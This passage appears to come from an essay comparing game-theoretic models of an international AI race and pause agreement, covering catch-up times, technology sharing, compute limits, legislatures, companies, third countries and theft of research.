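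In Gan's model, the leader's AI is as far ahead in capability after two years as before, but a cheating rival could catch up in less than half the time it would have needed at the start. For a legislature deciding how much to spend on inspection, catch-up time in months is the more useful measure of the lead.

The formula for catch-up time also gives a rough estimate of how much time to respond the leader would lose by sharing ordinary AI technology before a pause. If the leader shared enough to halve the gap, the follower would need about 8.2 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader would lose about a third of its time to respond rather than half, because the follower would soon have learned some of the shared technology anyway. The remaining 8.2 months would be uncomfortably close to the minimum of 6.9 months.

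Shared safety research does not have this drawback in the model, because Gan assumes that it makes AI safer without making it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues found that few safety methods can be separated so easily from capability gains. If adopting the methods also shortened the follower's catch-up time by about a month and a half, that would cancel the whole benefit, and the agreement would again end at month 18.9.

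The models differ most over computing power. In Gan's model, a limit that stopped the follower's research capacity from growing would let the leader keep its 12-month lead for as long as the limit lasted. The follower would probably want the leader's chips limited as well, since a leader can cheat too. If the leader's secret work also speeds up as its computing power grows, and a year's worth of progress would be decisive, the agreement in the basic example ends at month 12.4. In Stafford and Trager's model, a limit on the follower alone would make its threat to resume less believable and give the leader less reason to keep sharing. A leader that wanted both a compute limit and a believable promise to keep sharing might have to accept a limit on itself.

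### Legislatures, companies, other countries and thieves

Each model treats a country as a single player that wants one thing and can keep a promise for as long as it benefits from doing so. The US Senate's treatment of détente shows how unrealistic that can be. An American president who agreed to Stafford and Trager's bargain would have to transfer something to China after every discovery, for years, and any Congress could stop the transfers. In the model, a single missed transfer would permanently restart the race. Real governments would probably want milder penalties, so that a late vote in Congress would not end the bargain.

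The discoveries would mostly belong to companies. Stafford and Trager count a company's research as its government's if the government can control who gets access to it, for example through export controls. But blocking a sale is much easier than forcing a company to give its methods to foreign competitors. The government would have to buy the research or compel the company to share it, and the company might then do less research. Gan acknowledges that the model does not solve for how companies and governments would react to each other.

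Neither model includes a third country. If a third country sold the same technology without conditions, the leader would have nothing to offer. A third country close to the frontier might also overtake both states while they kept their promises to each other. Finke designed the withdrawal clause for this possibility, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

Theft would change what the leader has to offer the follower for staying out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, knowledge moves from one state to the other only when the leader hands it over. A follower that could steal the leader's older discoveries would already have most of what the leader was offering, and would want something more. Gan's model can treat stolen research as part of the ideas that spread from the leader, so better security slows the follower: halving the rate of spread lengthens the initial catch-up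 time from 12 months to 14.9. But the rate is fixed, so the follower cannot decide to steal more when it needs to. Stafford and Trager also end the game when the leader reaches transformative AI, before the follower could steal the weights.
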